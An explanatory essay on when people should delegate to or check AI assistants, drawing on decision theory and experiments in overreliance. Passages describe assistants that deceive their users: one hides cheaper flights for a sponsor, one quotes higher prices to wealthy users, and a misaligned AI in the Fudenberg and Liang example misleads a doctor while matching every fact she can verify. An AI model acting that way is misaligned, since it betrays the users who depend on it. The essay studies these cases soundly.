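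Human experts change too, but a doctor rarely changes all her habits overnight, as an assistant might after an update. Most updates are presumably meant as improvements, but one that makes an assistant better on average may make it worse at the one job a particular user gives it. If the provider announces a new version, the user can go back to checking for a while, but a new line in a hidden system prompt can change the assistant without any warning.

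Finally, one assistant serves millions of people, so a single fault can cause the same error for all of them. Nguyen notes that errors spread easily once people rely on a source without questioning it. He draws on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems such as the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Perrow, systems whose parts act directly on whatever they receive are very efficient but fail badly, because nobody interprets what one part passes to the next.

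If an assistant makes the same mistake for everyone, a person who relies on it loses an independent second opinion. Her own risk doesn't change. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the assistant gets her flight wrong, that chance is the same whether or not it makes the mistake for others. But a friend who confirms the baggage limit may have asked the same model. Similarly, Hardwig's patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but if those doctors all consulted the same assistant, their agreement adds much less than it seems to.

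People share encyclopaedias and textbooks too, and a shared error can be easier to discover and correct than a private one. When millions of people receive the same wrong baggage limit, some will find out at the airport and complain, and the provider can correct it for everybody, whereas one travel agent's bad habit might last her whole career. But this works only if somebody notices the error, and there may be no complaints if an assistant leaves the same cheap flight off everyone's list. A second assistant could help if it uses a different model and a different fare database, though two products with different names may share both.

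None of these differences makes unchecked reliance unreasonable in every case. But because of them, the user's reasons for trusting a notebook or a doctor don't carry over to an assistant, and she needs separate reasons to trust it.

### Not checking an answer and having no grounds for trust

Nguyen warns against confusing what trust is with why someone came to trust. A climber may stop questioning a rope because it has held her many times. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever Nguyen hands him without question, though he has never had evidence or any other reason for that trust.

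Suppose two travellers each accept a $420 flight their assistant suggests, without looking any further. One spent her first few months comparing the assistant's suggestions with her own searches, and found out how its provider makes money. The other installed it yesterday and liked the way it wrote. They behave identically today, but the first had already done some checking before she got this answer. Experiments are needed to find out how many people are in the second traveller's position.

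A person doesn't have to begin by trusting an assistant blindly, because she could gather evidence long before she had one and can compare its answers with a timetable. Some other kinds of trust may not be able to wait for grounds. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) argues that a basic form of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs at all, and that people have it towards their senses and surroundings as well as other people. This is plausible for eyesight, since a person who didn't trust her eyes could hardly gather evidence about anything.

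A person's grounds for trusting an assistant also cover only some tasks. Nguyen trusts his doctor about medicine, but that doesn't mean he trusts her to play jazz. From months of comparisons, the careful traveller has learned something about how well the assistant handles short flights on routes she knows, but almost nothing about how well it can judge whether two medicines are safe together.

Her grounds for not checking also help her notice when she should start again. If she stopped because no airline was paying for placement, she loses that reason when she learns that one now is. The traveller who simply liked the assistant's writing may read the same news and see no connection with her next flight.

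## When delegating is the better bet

The traveller often has to decide whether an assistant should book her flights before she knows which flights will be on offer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats this as a second-order decision, a term from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The first-order decision is which flight to take, and the second-order decision is how to make that choice, for example by following a rule, keeping to a routine or delegating. People often make the second-order decision in advance to save effort later. Someone who delegates is making a bet, because she accepts choices she hasn't seen, expecting them to be better than her own.

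Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when delegating is a good bet. They point out that people constantly delegate to others whose aims differ from theirs. Investors use advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. Both can be sensible if the adviser or doctor knows enough to make up for the difference. Whether an assistant is aligned enough for a job therefore depends on what else it offers the user.

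The framework has three factors. Accuracy is how close the assistant's beliefs are to the truth, such as its estimate of the chance of missing a connection. Value alignment is how closely its aims match the user's, such as whether it gives the recital as much weight as she does. Reach is the range of situations and options open to the assistant but not to her, such as watching fares all night while she sleeps.

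### Handing over every decision

Suppose for now that the assistant wants exactly what the traveller wants and has the same options, so they differ only in what they believe. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) compare letting it make every decision for her to giving someone power of attorney. They proved that she should do this if and only if she has what they call total trust in its estimates.

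Total trust is a condition on how she would react to learning what the assistant thinks. Take the value of a travel voucher. If she learned that the assistant's estimate was $40 or more, she would then expect the voucher to be worth $40 or more herself. She has total trust if the same holds for every quantity and every threshold. In symbols, let H(X) be what she expects a quantity X to be, let A(X) be what the assistant expects, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

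H(X | A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Now let S be the result of leaving a choice to the assistant, and O any option she could pick herself. The theorem is:

H(S) ≥ H(O) in every possible decision, if and only if she totally trusts the assistant.

Wherever total trust fails, even slightly, there is some decision that it would be a mistake to delegate. Suppose the assistant overrates vouchers, so that on hearing an estimate of $40 or more, she would expect a voucher to be worth only $30. An airline now offers her the voucher or $39 in cash. If the assistant estimates in whole dollars, it takes the voucher whenever its estimate is $40 or more, and she can then expect $30 instead of $39. In all other cases she gets $39 at best, so she would do better to take the cash without asking the assistant.

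Total trust doesn't require a person to copy the assistant's opinions, or the assistant to be certain. Dorst and colleagues describe someone who thinks two possibilities equally likely and can consult an expert. The expert will be 90% confident of the first possibility if it is true, and 80% confident of the second if that is true. Because the expert always leans towards the truth, it is better to let the expert decide, even though the expert is never certain. If the expert were instead 80% confident of whichever possibility was false, following the expert would be worse than guessing. Dorst and colleagues also prove that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

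Few real advisers meet this standard. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, an assistant may be much better than the traveller at predicting fares but much worse at predicting how her daughter would react to her absence.

The standard becomes harder still when the assistant may have aims of its own. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that the user learns everything about what the assistant believes and pursues. Call this information K. They prove that she should delegate every decision if and only if, whatever K turns out to be, the following holds for any two acts a and b:

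if H(a | K) > H(b | K), then A(a) > A(b).

Here H measures how good an act is by her aims, and A by the assistant's. In words, whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning all this about the assistant, the assistant must prefer it too. It also follows that if the assistant thinks one event more likely than another, she must not think it less likely once she knows K.

This is close to complete agreement. If she would still prefer the $420 direct flight that lands at 2:00 p.m., and the assistant prefers the $260 one that lands at 4:40 p.m., the condition fails. One such disagreement is enough, because the theorem covers so many kinds of decisions that some will depend on it. The proof also assumes the assistant is certain of its own beliefs and aims, which is doubtful for a language model. But few users want to hand over everything, and the theorem doesn't rule out handing over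 a single kind of task.

### Handing over one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues use bets on rain to show how much less delegating a single kind of task requires. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and the user doesn't yet know its price. She thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. A forecaster who could decide for her will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She considers this forecaster far too cautious, because she is certain that it will rain if the forecast is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%.

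If the ticket costs 50 cents, she would expect only to break even on her own. The forecaster buys it only when the forecast is 60%, which earns her 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents on average. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the forecaster never buys it. She would object to that if she heard a forecast of 60%, since she would then be sure of rain. But she wouldn't have bought the ticket on her own either, so she loses nothing by delegating. The same calculation for other prices shows that delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and that it is better at any price between 40 and 60 cents. She can therefore delegate all bets of this kind to a forecaster she often disagrees with.

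A third option is to ask for the forecast and then decide. At 90 cents she would buy the ticket on hearing 60% and gain 10 cents, so asking beats both delegating and deciding alone. If she has time to ask and knows how to interpret the answer, she may do better to use an assistant for information and make the choice herself.

For a whole class of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues compare expected losses. They consider offers that a person can only accept or refuse. A perfect chooser, who always knew how things would turn out, would accept every winning offer and refuse every losing one. A real chooser's expected loss, L, is how far she falls short of that on average. It includes what she loses on bad offers she accepts and what she misses on good offers she refuses. The average takes account of how likely she thinks each outcome is and how often she expects each offer to come up. If she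 and the assistant would face the same offers, she should delegate when

L(assistant) ≤ L(user).

A person can reasonably delegate to an assistant that makes some choices she would object to, as long as those choices do her no more harm in total than her own mistakes would.

### A box that holds −5, 3 or 8

A small example from the same paper shows how misalignment can cancel out an advantage in accuracy. Alice can open a box and get what is inside, or leave it shut and get 0. The box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. These values average 2, so she always opens it and gets 2 on average.

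A helper offers to decide for Alice whether to open her box. The helper first looks into a different box and learns one value that Alice's box doesn't hold. If that value is 8, her box holds either −5 or 3, which average −1, so a helper who shares her aims leaves it shut. Otherwise, the remaining values average more than 0, so this helper opens it.

Herrmann and colleagues then give the helper a bias. Opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to the helper than to Alice, as if the helper earned a commission for opening boxes or disliked opening them. The two biases are equally likely, and Alice doesn't know which one the helper has. The table shows what she receives in each of six equally likely cases.

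| Box holds | Helper rules out | Shared aims | Bias of +4 | Bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | | 14/6 | 12/6 | 11/6 |

Alice expects 2 on her own. A helper who shares her aims brings her 14/6, or about 2.33. The biased helper brings her 12/6 or 11/6, depending on the bias, which averages 23/12, or about 1.92. She should delegate only to the helper who shares her aims.

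Expected losses lead to the same conclusion. A perfect chooser would earn 44/12 on average, and Alice falls 20/12 short of that while the biased helper falls 21/12 short. Herrmann and colleagues also calculate a score that subtracts gains from losses. Their paper is inconsistent about the helper's gain, which is 32/12 in the main text but adds up to 43/12 in the appendix table. The helper's score is worse than Alice's with either figure.

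With a bias of +4, the helper opens the box every time, as Alice would have done, so its extra information makes no difference. With a bias of −3, the helper is too cautious and opens the box only when −5 is ruled out. If opening were worth only half a point more or less to the helper than to Alice, the bias would do no harm, because the helper would make the same choice in all six cases as one who shared her aims. Misalignment hurts Alice only when it is large enough to change a choice. Similarly, a $5 commission could sway an assistant's choice between two nearly equal flights, but it probably wouldn't make the assistant pass over one that was $70 cheaper.

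The example also leaves out the effort of deciding, and saving that effort is the main reason people use assistants. Alice loses only 1/12, or about 0.08, by delegating to the biased helper instead of choosing for herself. If avoiding the time and trouble of choosing were worth 0.1 to her, she would do better to delegate even to this helper.

### What reach can add or ruin

So far Alice and her helper have faced the same box. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the helper has exactly her beliefs and aims but has access to more boxes. Alice is equally likely to face each of three boxes. One holds −6, 3 or 9, and is worth 2 on average. Another holds −8, −4 or 12, and is worth 0. The last holds −10, 2 or 3, which averages about −1.67, so she leaves it shut and gets 0. Across the three, she expects about 0.67. The helper may face any of these or two more, one that holds 1, 2, 3 or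 4 and one that always holds 5. If all five are equally likely, the helper expects 1.9. Alice should delegate, even if the helper charges a fee of up to about 1.23.

If the box of fives instead always held −20, and somebody paid the helper 25 to open it, the average would fall to −3.1. Alice would do much better alone, because she could never reach that box. A helper who shared her aims would leave it shut and still average 0.9. Extra reach is therefore most dangerous in an assistant that is also misaligned or makes mistakes.

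Herrmann and colleagues note that an assistant's great reach can even make up for its working against its user. Suppose the cheapest suitable fare the traveller can find is $310, while an assistant can buy from a wholesaler whose suitable fares are all below $280. Even if it chose the most expensive of these, she would save more than $30. But the payment card that lets it buy from the wholesaler would also let it buy a $1,900 non-refundable ticket that she would never have considered.

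Because the user and the assistant may face different offers, Herrmann and colleagues can't simply compare losses here. They compare scores, where the score S is the expected loss minus the expected gain from good offers accepted, and a lower score is better. The rule is to delegate when

S(assistant, with the offers it would face) ≤ S(user, with the offers she would face).

In the five-box example, the scores are −1.57 for the helper and −0.11 for Alice, so the rule also favours delegating. But refusing a good offer makes a person's score worse, even though it leaves her with 0, just as refusing a bad one does. When the score and the average payoff disagree, the average payoff seems the better guide, since it is what the user ends up with.

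### When checking pays

A traveller who delegates a booking can often still check it before the sale becomes final. By this text's own arithmetic, a check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Suppose an assistant gets 2% of a traveler's bookings wrong, and checking a booking catches 90% of the errors. The check takes ten minutes, which costs her $3.33 if she values her time at $20 an hour. If an error would cost her $50, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50, or $0.90, so she shouldn't check. If an error would cost her $1,000, as the wrong dates on a family's non-refundable tickets might, checking saves an average of $18, so she should. Checking is worthwhile when an error would cost her more than about $185.

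*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more general version of this inequality, called the verification surplus. This version lets the person choose how hard to check and subtracts the effort of redoing the work when a check finds an error. It also accounts for the fact that catching an error helps only if the person can then get the task right herself. A patient who notices that an assistant's account of her medicines contradicts itself may not know which half is correct.

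The catch rate of 90% may be far too high. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate a catch rate from diagnoses clinicians made with and without AI, and for one clinician, over 38 cases, the estimate was about 9%. Working alone, this clinician got 45% of cases entirely right and the AI got 37%, while the clinician with the AI's help got 40%. This is only an illustration, and the standard was strict, since a case counted as right only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. But if the traveller's check caught 9% of errors instead of 90%, it wouldn't be worth doing until the loss reached about $1,850. She wouldn't have reason to check even the $1,000 booking, because she would probably miss the mistake.

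The effort needed to check work also varies greatly within one task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even when people review everything it produces, if reviewing takes much less effort than producing. This is true of copying figures out of documents, for example, but not of work that is mostly judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Booking a flight involves both kinds of work, since the arrival time takes almost no effort to check but the choice of flight takes much more.

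A person can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that takes five minutes on average to find an error. If an error takes ten hours to sort out later but only ten minutes to repair on the spot, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, someone who checks for exactly the right length of time leaves the same share of errors in her finished work however good the assistant is. When the assistant improves, she checks less, which saves time but doesn't make her work more accurate. Her work becomes more accurate only when the assistant is so reliable that she can stop checking altogether.

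### Where the calculation misleads

These calculations use average error rates, which can greatly understate the loss if errors cluster where the stakes are high. Suppose a traveller delegates 100 bookings and the assistant gets 2 wrong. An error would cost her $50 on 90 of the bookings and $1,000 on the other 10. If errors are equally likely on every booking, she should expect to lose $290 in total. If both errors are among the 10 high-stakes bookings, she loses $2,000. The assistant's overall error rate is 2% in both cases, but in the second its error rate on the high-stakes bookings is 20%.

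Errors are quite likely to cluster in this way, because expensive trips tend to involve more people, more connections and stranger rules than cheap ones. Users may make the problem worse. According to research that Huang and colleagues cite, people rely more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when it is less accurate at them, and they check less carefully when a task is complex or they are short of time. A traveller applying the inequality should therefore use the error rate for the kind of booking she is making.

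A disloyal assistant's errors aren't random. If it hides the $240 flight in favour of a sponsored one, the traveller can confirm the date, price and arrival time and find nothing wrong. Her check can't catch this, so it is worthless here however large the loss. The harm may also fall on particular people. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for cases in which a personal agent recommends higher prices to users whose private information suggests they are wealthy. If that happens, an average over all users is no guide to what a wealthy user will pay.

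*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how far a misaligned AI could mislead someone while matching everything that person can verify. Suppose a doctor knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The AI receives another fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 60% and 40%. The treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, but the AI reports that it works for two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with what the doctor already knows. The doctor then treats everyone in the larger group, and none of them benefits.

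This is a deliberate worst case, in which the AI has accurate information and acts to cause harm. A sponsored assistant is only biased toward a particular sale. Fudenberg and Liang's decision maker can limit how many cases the AI can influence, which helps against both. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. The same limit restricts how much good an aligned AI can do. Similarly, a spending cap on an assistant protects the user from a ruinous purchase but also blocks some good ones.

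Some losses are permanent, and a dollar figure can understate them. Suppose an assistant that manages someone's savings has a 49 in 50 chance of gaining her $100 and a 1 in 50 chance of losing her $2,000. On average she gains $58, so a rich person should accept. But if the $2,000 is her rent, she could lose her home. Decision theory can deal with this if she counts all the harm eviction would do her, not just the missing money. She may find that harm hard to quantify, and the harm of a missed recital, which has no price, even harder.

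Permanent losses also limit how much she can learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which a person sometimes delegates, sometimes decides for herself, and gradually shifts towards whichever works better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method usually settled on the right policy. They acknowledge that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It works well for reordering printer paper, but someone deciding whether to let an assistant negotiate the sale of her house may get only one trial.

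The most serious difficulty is that users don't know the numbers. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains, economists concluded long before AI assistants that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues object that the older models treat the agent's bias as known. Their framework allows the user to be uncertain about the bias, but she still has to say how likely each possible bias is. Alice at least knew that the bias was +4 or −3 with even odds. The traveller doesn't know her assistant's possible biases or their odds, and she can't learn them from its bookings if she never sees the flights it left out. She could estimate its rate of obvious errors from a sample of her own tasks, but that would tell her little about its aims.

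The framework also assumes that the assistant has consistent beliefs and aims and always acts on them, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of AI systems. This matters less than it might seem, because a user can still estimate how well an erratic assistant's choices serve her on average, though she will need more experience with it than with a consistent one.

People who lack the numbers may rely on guesses that favour delegating. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who assume that an AI has the preferences of a typical human, or their own. The more strongly they assume either, the more likely they are to delegate. A traveller who cares a great deal about the recital could easily assume that her assistant gives it the same weight.

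Overestimating an assistant's reliability usually loses more time than underestimating it. Using the same figures as before, Lijo calculates that if an assistant makes errors in more than about 8.5% of drafts, someone who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time that undetected errors take up later. Someone who thinks it ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking.

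Lijo also tested the effect of overestimating reliability by having an AI model review AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error its checks found, so the rest got through because it checked too rarely. But the reviewer was also told exactly what a check and an error would cost, which people rarely know, so the experiment can't show how strongly a person would react to the same false assurance.

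## Whether people's reliance matches the assistant's reliability

How well a person decides when to rely on an assistant depends on how accurately they estimate how often it is right. A traveller who has an assistant find her a flight can rarely check her estimate, because she sees only one flight and its price. In experiments, researchers know which of the assistant's answers are wrong, so they can count how many wrong answers people accept.

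### Two rates that measure calibration

Engineers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. But trust is an attitude, and a wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it. A more useful concept is therefore calibrated reliance, the match between how much a person relies on an assistant for a task and how reliable it is at that task.

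In *From Process to Evidence*, a paper on lawyers' use of AI, Williams (2026) explains that two rates are enough to measure whether a person's reliance matches the assistant's reliability for a given tool and task: how often the person accepts correct output and how often they catch wrong output. Reliance is appropriate if both rates are high. A person who accepts wrong output they could have caught is overrelying.

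A person can catch all of an assistant's errors by rejecting every answer, so the number of errors caught is not enough to judge her reliance. Suppose four people use an assistant that gets 90 of 100 questions right. Each person would get half of the questions right alone, and each works out her own answer whenever she rejects the assistant's.

| Person | Correct answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Right in the end (of 100) |
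|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Suspicious | 80 | 6 | 88 |
| Selective | 88 | 6 | 92 |

The suspicious person catches six errors and corrects three of them. But she also rejects ten good answers and replaces five of those with wrong ones, so she does worse than the person who checks nothing. The selective person catches the same number of errors but rejects only two good answers, so she does better than both. If these people always got the right answer on their own, rejecting good advice would only waste their time.

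Professionals may refuse good advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access seem to have either ignored good suggestions or failed to get them from the model.

A single catch rate also may not show that someone misses every error of one kind. As Williams points out, a lawyer who looks up every case cited in a draft can still miss a case the draft left out, just as the traveller can miss a flight left off her list.

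### An assistant that was secretly wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates in three experiments totaling 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

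In the first experiment, 121 people worked without an assistant and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had an assistant, and they solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These averages include the puzzles for which people never opened the assistant, nearly half of the total, so the effect was larger when people did consult it. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, therefore understates the effect when it describes this gain of 25 points and loss of 15 as what happened when people consulted the AI.

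When people consulted the assistant, they accepted 92.7% of its correct answers, but also 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the assistant also raised people's average self-rated confidence to 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with correct help did much better under the time limit than people working alone with unlimited time.

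In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they received, while people without payment or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also accepted 92.2% of the correct answers they received, compared with 87.6%. They were better at telling correct answers from faulty ones, though they still followed most of the bad advice. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

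People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using an assistant. In cognitive offloading, a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps reasoning, as when she adds up a bill on a calculator and notices if the total looks odd. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the tool's answer as her own judgement with hardly any scrutiny.

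The count covers cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In 73.2% of them, the person followed the wrong answer, which counted as surrender. In 19.7%, the person rejected it and found the right one, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the assistant's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

This measure depends only on the final answer, so it can't show how much anyone thought. Someone who studied the assistant's explanation for two minutes and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The 73.2% is good evidence that people missed errors, but weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

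Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually better may be the best policy. Hardwig's patient defers to her doctor for the same reason. Shaw and Nave's results support this point more strongly than they suggest. With an assistant that was right on half the puzzles, people solved about 51% overall, compared with 45.8% for people without one. The unpaid, unhurried groups in the later experiments also did better on puzzles with the assistant, by 5 and 7 points. Even a sabotaged assistant didn't lower their scores on average, because they weren't good at these puzzles to begin with. Only the group with payment and feedback did no better with the assistant, solving 63.3% with it and 64.2% without.

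The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because in the first experiment confidence went up by about 12 points and accuracy by only about 5. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 points, and having the assistant raised that to about 26. A traveller who is too sure of an answer is less likely to check it or keep a backup plan.

### What trick puzzles leave open

These puzzles differ from ordinary requests in ways that probably matter. The assistant's wrong answer was the one most people think of first, so someone who guesses 10 cents and then sees the assistant give the same answer seems to have a second opinion that agrees with hers. A wrong baggage limit usually wouldn't match what the traveller already believed, which might make her warier. But she might also have no idea of her own to compare it with.

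The error rate was also far higher than participants had reason to expect. Someone whose chatbot has handled sums well for a year has good grounds for accepting its next answer, but the experimenters had secretly made the answers less reliable. The experiments may therefore be better evidence of how people react when a reliable assistant suddenly gets worse, as it might after a bad update, than of how they normally behave. Errors are rarer in everyday use, which may make people even less likely to notice them.

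Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they studied one kind of reasoning, in a controlled setting and a single session. The stakes were also tiny, and someone who would accept a wrong answer about a bat and a ball might still double-check the dates on a $1,000 ticket.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a person can admit that she doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how an assistant affects that willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details unlikely to appear in online text, so that the model they used would nearly always invent a wrong answer.

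In the first experiment, people without an assistant declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult one declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, these rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Participants with an assistant were more confident but less accurate. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 and they answered 10% of the questions correctly. Participants without an assistant averaged 29.6 and answered 28% correctly. Some people with the assistant must therefore have given up correct answers that they already had or could have guessed.

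Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, since the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and chatbots answer most questions about films quite well. The experiments with money are stronger evidence. When a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, people consulted the assistant slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. Evidently they could doubt it more than they had been doing, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. On these averages, people with the assistant lost about 38 cents over the six questions, people without it lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

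It is still unknown how much less often people admit ignorance when they use an assistant that is usually right. With such an assistant, it would often be an improvement for people to answer more questions.

### How beliefs carry over between tasks

People use one assistant for many tasks, and it may be excellent at one and poor at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied what happens when people switch between tasks. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in random order. Before each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Afterwards, they saw the correct answer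 and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

Their estimates carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues think a rational person would start afresh. That seems too strict, because a system that does one job well is somewhat more likely to do another well, especially if nothing else is known about it. But carrying an estimate over can mislead people, as when someone who has just watched the assistant answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly expects too much of it on grammar.

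People also learned slowly. After each right or wrong answer, they changed their estimates by only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, requires. Suppose someone believes the assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. After one wrong answer, she should lower her estimate to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. If she moves only half as far, she stops at about 67%.

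People acted on these estimates. They let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they felt confident in their own ability. They saw the correct answer after every trial, which the traveller rarely does with her flights, yet after thirty trials their estimates still lagged behind the evidence.

### Checking that doesn't depend on trust

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they said they trusted a chatbot's answers and how much they said they checked them. 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect linear decrease in checking as trust rises. The data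 are also consistent with a weak negative correlation, down to about −0.15.

Whether people check an answer seems to depend partly on what it is about. In the survey, 68% said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers, and only 37% creative ideas. This is sensible, since creative ideas aren't right or wrong in the way facts and numbers are.

The survey is limited because most respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering, and Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each. People may also say they check more than they do. Shaw and Nave observed people's behavior instead, and found that those who trusted the assistant more tended to follow its wrong answers more often. Both results could hold if people check certain things out of habit, however much they trust the assistant, but those who trust it more are readier to accept its answer when a check is inconclusive.

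*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews research on how users deal with false output, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A traveller may suspect that the baggage limit an assistant gave her is out of date and still pack by it because she is late. Or she may check it on a page that has the same mistake. Making people more doubtful therefore doesn't always make them rely on fewer wrong answers.

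### Warnings and descriptions of where a system fails

The remedy users see most often is a line under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the evidence that such general warnings work is weak and mixed. In one experiment they review, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT warning followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

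Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task, but that the evidence is still limited. No study in their review compared how carefully people check different types of content, such as medical advice and opening hours.

The two rates explain the difference. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives the traveller no reason to doubt one more than another. If it has any effect, it may make her like the suspicious person in the table, who rejects too many good answers. If she instead learns that her assistant handles airline timetables well but often takes dates from old web pages, she can accept the arrival time and check when the recital starts.

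Other aids make answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues find that links to sources and noticeable inconsistencies in an answer are associated with less reliance on wrong output, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Payment with immediate feedback was the clearest success in Shaw and Nave's work because it improved both rates. It is also the hardest to reproduce outside an experiment, because whoever gives the feedback has to know the right answer.

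Good descriptions of failures are also scarce. New York's courts and bar associations tell lawyers to understand the limits of their AI tools and verify the output accordingly, but Williams finds that nobody has collected the error rates lawyers would need to do this. He describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification, yet one of its lawyers filed documents containing false AI-generated material. The policy required the lawyer to check the output but didn't specify how much checking that tool and task needed.

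### Whether use erodes the skill needed to check

Knowing where an assistant fails is little help to someone who can't recognise the failure. If people lose skills by handing over the work, they may catch fewer errors the longer they use an assistant. The best evidence, from medicine and education, is mixed.

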